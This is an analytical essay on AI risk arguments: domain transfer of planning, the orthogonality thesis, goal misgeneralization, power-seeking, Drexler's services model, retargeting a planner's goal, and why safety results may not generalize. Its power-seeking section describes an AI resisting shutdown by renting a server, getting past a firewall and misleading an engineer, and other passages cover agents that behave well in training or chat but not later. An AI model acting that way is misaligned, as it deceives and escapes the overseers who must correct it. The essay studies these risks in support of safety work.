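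In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson's view, because the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger. Hanson replied that it was one more simple tool, and that broad ability would still require complicated combinations of tools. AlphaGo Zero also still relied on domain knowledge, which it produced itself and which was all about Go. Its success is better evidence for a general method of learning than for a planner that works in unfamiliar domains.

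A later review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges that Hanson's predictions did slightly better over the following 15 years. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's hand-written facts were unpromising. But he had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's, whereas progress depended on enormous increases in computing power. Several commenters disputed the review's verdicts. Language models are partial evidence for both sides, because they owe much of their ability to knowledge in human writing but acquired it through one fairly simple training method.

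More recent evidence supports transfer but doesn't show a sudden jump. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, scheduling and web research. None involved programming, yet the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The model also ran formal tests of its code in nearly twice as many attempts as before.

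Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain to four abilities: choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping the larger purpose in mind and checking results. Only the first is clearly part of planning, and the experiment did not show that the length or structure of the office tasks caused the improvement. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose much faster, but some of that rise came from better harnesses, and practice on similar games may account for more.

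Even if planning ability does not transfer between fields, a model could still improve quickly in many of them if a company trained it on all of them at once. The developers would have more warning than if ability did transfer, because they would have chosen the training fields and would know where to expect gains.

### Capable systems with the wrong goals

A planner that accepts any goal will also accept a harmful one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes a more general idea, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. An extremely intelligent AI could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions, such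 as a system too simple to have complicated goals.

The orthogonality thesis separates planning from goals, not from domain knowledge, so it does not depend on any of the three senses of separability. A system that could plan only in chemistry might still have the goal of making poison. The thesis is easy to demonstrate for formally described tasks, because anyone can change the goal in a PDDL file without changing the planner. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version for far more capable systems, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

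The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that an AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity might therefore also be clever enough to recognise that its goal was bad and change it.

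In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that an AI would judge any proposed change of goal by the goal it already had. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would not, so the AI would keep its goal however well it understood ethics. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. He also leaves open some questions about whether objective moral facts exist.

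Häggström's reply works best for a system organised around one explicit final goal. If a network's behaviour comes from many learned habits, it may have no single standard by which to reject a new goal. It might then be easier to persuade, though not necessarily towards better goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) raises a different objection, that separating intelligence from values is highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect a system trained for one purpose to have knowledge suited to that purpose. The objection does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that other combinations are possible. It also applies less well to language models, which learn from text on almost every subject and can then take a different goal from each prompt.

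The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals training will produce. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated one way that training can produce the wrong goal. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its ability had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

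More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Developers can vary the right feature only if they know which one might mislead the network. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for opening chests, each of which required a key. The network trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when it picked up a key in a maze without a door.

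Goal misgeneralization does not require transfer across domains, since the CoinRun network never leaves its game. The network only has to remain competent in a situation where its learned goal and the intended goal lead to different actions. But transfer affects how much harm can follow, because an agent that can plan in an unfamiliar domain may pursue the wrong goal effectively there, whereas an agent without that ability will mostly fail whatever its goal.

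*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that favour the same behaviour in every training situation, where pursuing one elsewhere would be very bad according to the other. It proves that there is a capable agent that behaves perfectly in training but pursues the wrong goal later. The theorem does not show how likely training is to produce this agent rather than one with the intended goal.

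### Seeking power

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

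Such a system might seek power because power is useful for many different goals. Bostrom makes a similar argument about self-preservation. An AI with a future goal is more likely to achieve it if the AI still exists then. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it does not value its own survival.

Carlsmith's three properties require a system to plan well in enough of the domains that bring power, but not in every domain, and they do not require a separate planner. The system probably also has to combine its abilities in those domains. For example, a plan to avoid being switched off might involve renting a server, getting past a firewall and misleading an engineer. A system that could do each of these things but never combine them would be less dangerous.

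If planning ability and domain competence vary independently, a system could be capable of agentic planning but lack strategic awareness. A program that knows only the Go board can plan many moves ahead, but it will never try to win by bribing its opponent. Developers might hope to make a strong planner safer by keeping it similarly ignorant of people and institutions, but this would be difficult with a language model, because ordinary text contains a great deal of information about both.

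The theoretical case for power-seeking is also incomplete. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), there is still no satisfactory general way to formalise the claim that power is useful for most goals, and no formal argument for it. The same paper notes that arguing from power-seeking to catastrophe requires further premises, including the orthogonality thesis. An AI that gained power to promote human welfare might not cause a catastrophe.

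Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks will also teach it to keep overcoming obstacles, so that it behaves as though it wants things, and that its developers cannot reliably control what those things will be. This argument requires persistence to transfer from the training tasks to new situations, but it does not require that anyone can find a planner or a goal inside the network.

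The office-work experiment gives this argument modest support. In the attempts Ritchie and colleagues compared, the trained model kept to its larger goals better in both software and office tasks. But those goals came from its instructions, so the change could simply make it a more dependable assistant. Everitt and colleagues measured shortfalls in goal-directedness, which are evidence against relentless goal pursuit, though models with more reasoning training may differ.

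### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler doubts that general ability requires a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job. One might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop new services as people need them. Together they could provide almost any ability without any one system pursuing long-term goals.

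Planning could be one of the services in Drexler's model. Strips, for example, returns a plan and stops, and someone else decides whether to use it. The model is therefore compatible with planning as a separate component. It is also compatible with planning that develops separately in each domain, because developers could then train a different service for each domain.

Strong transfer across domains makes Drexler's model of specialised services less convincing as a prediction, because one general system could replace many of them. Companies already sell the same language model for programming, research and office work. They can still limit what it does each time by giving it one task, a fixed budget and only a few tools. A general model used this way keeps some of the safety advantages Drexler had in mind.

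Such limits are harder to maintain in long projects because someone has to keep track of the overall purpose. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of a company reviewing its software subscriptions. Cancelling a cheap, rarely used tool would save money, but it might also break a connection that a more important tool relies on. A service responsible only for cancellations could easily miss this, which gives customers a reason to prefer an agent that handles the whole review. A defender of Drexler's model could reply that a manager can supervise the project, or that another bounded service can check each cancellation before it happens.

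How safe this is depends on how the services are connected. If a planning service chooses each step and other services carry it out without anyone reviewing the plan, the collection can behave like a single agent. Dividing the software into services would then do little to prevent it from pursuing a harmful goal.

### Finding the planner and changing its goal

A separate planner could also make AI safer. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, johnswentworth proposes a method called retargeting the search, which has three steps:

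1. Find the AI's internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Set the goal of that process to the chosen concept.

Researchers would change only the outermost goal, so the AI could still set its own subgoals. If the method worked, they could set the intended goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced it.

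They would still have to choose a good target. johnswentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that even if the AI has a concept corresponding to what people care about, that concept may be very fuzzy.

Retargeting the search requires the planner to be a separate part of the system, and even then the planner might perform badly with its new goal. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that uses specialised heuristics to judge which moves are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its stored endgame solutions would no longer be suitable, so Stockfish would be much less able to achieve its new goal.

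johnswentworth expects a more general system to avoid this problem, because its heuristics would not be tied to one goal. Another commenter thought that a retargeted AI could be somewhat inefficient and still good enough, provided it did not face too much competition from AIs that nobody had retargeted. This disagreement is partly about transfer, because it depends on how much of a planner's skill survives a change of goal.

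Experiments so far give the proposal only limited support. The Sokoban network plans, but it cannot be given a different kind of goal. The maze network can be given a new target, though it may not be planning. The rhyme experiments found no outermost search to retarget.

johnswentworth suggests that an AI without a retargetable search might be less dangerous, if dangerous intelligence turns out to require one. The Sokoban network is a reason for caution about this. It reliably pursues a goal even though its planning and its knowledge of the game share the same weights. A much larger network might learn to trade shares, write persuasive messages and break into computers, with planning mixed into its knowledge of each field. If it had a harmful goal, it could pursue that goal in all three fields, and researchers would have no single planner to retarget.

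### Whether a safe result carries over

Developers cannot test a model in every situation where people will use it. If planning transfers across domains, a model may fail a dangerous task only because it lacks knowledge that somebody could later supply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, succeeded on DiG-bench once it received the rules. A tester who wants to know whether a model could plan an attack on a power grid should therefore try giving it an accurate description of the grid. Strong planning in harmless but unfamiliar domains would also be a warning.

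If planning develops separately in each domain, neither precaution is as informative. Testers would have to assess planning in each dangerous domain, because weak planning in one would be poor evidence of weak planning in another.

Tests of ability are not enough to tell whether a model will behave safely, and safe behaviour may transfer to new tasks less well than skill does. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares systems that learned from a teacher who performed tasks safely with systems whose teacher ignored safety. Both learned their training tasks about equally easily, but the systems with the safe teacher found it considerably harder to carry the behaviour over to new tasks. The researchers think this is partly because the safe way to do something depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, a cleaning robot should pour water into a bucket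 but not over an electrical socket.

A model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it acts as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several models' scores fell by similar amounts on standard tests of safety and truthfulness, but the models differed clearly in how they behaved as agents.

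Harmful behaviour, by contrast, can spread from one domain to others. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes research by Betley and colleagues in which training language models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, caused misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas. Testers who find a failure in one domain therefore have good reason to look for failures in others, but a good result is much weaker evidence about untested domains. A bank that wants a model to make payments should test it on payments, with the tools it will have in use, even if the model has handled the bank's email perfectly for a year.
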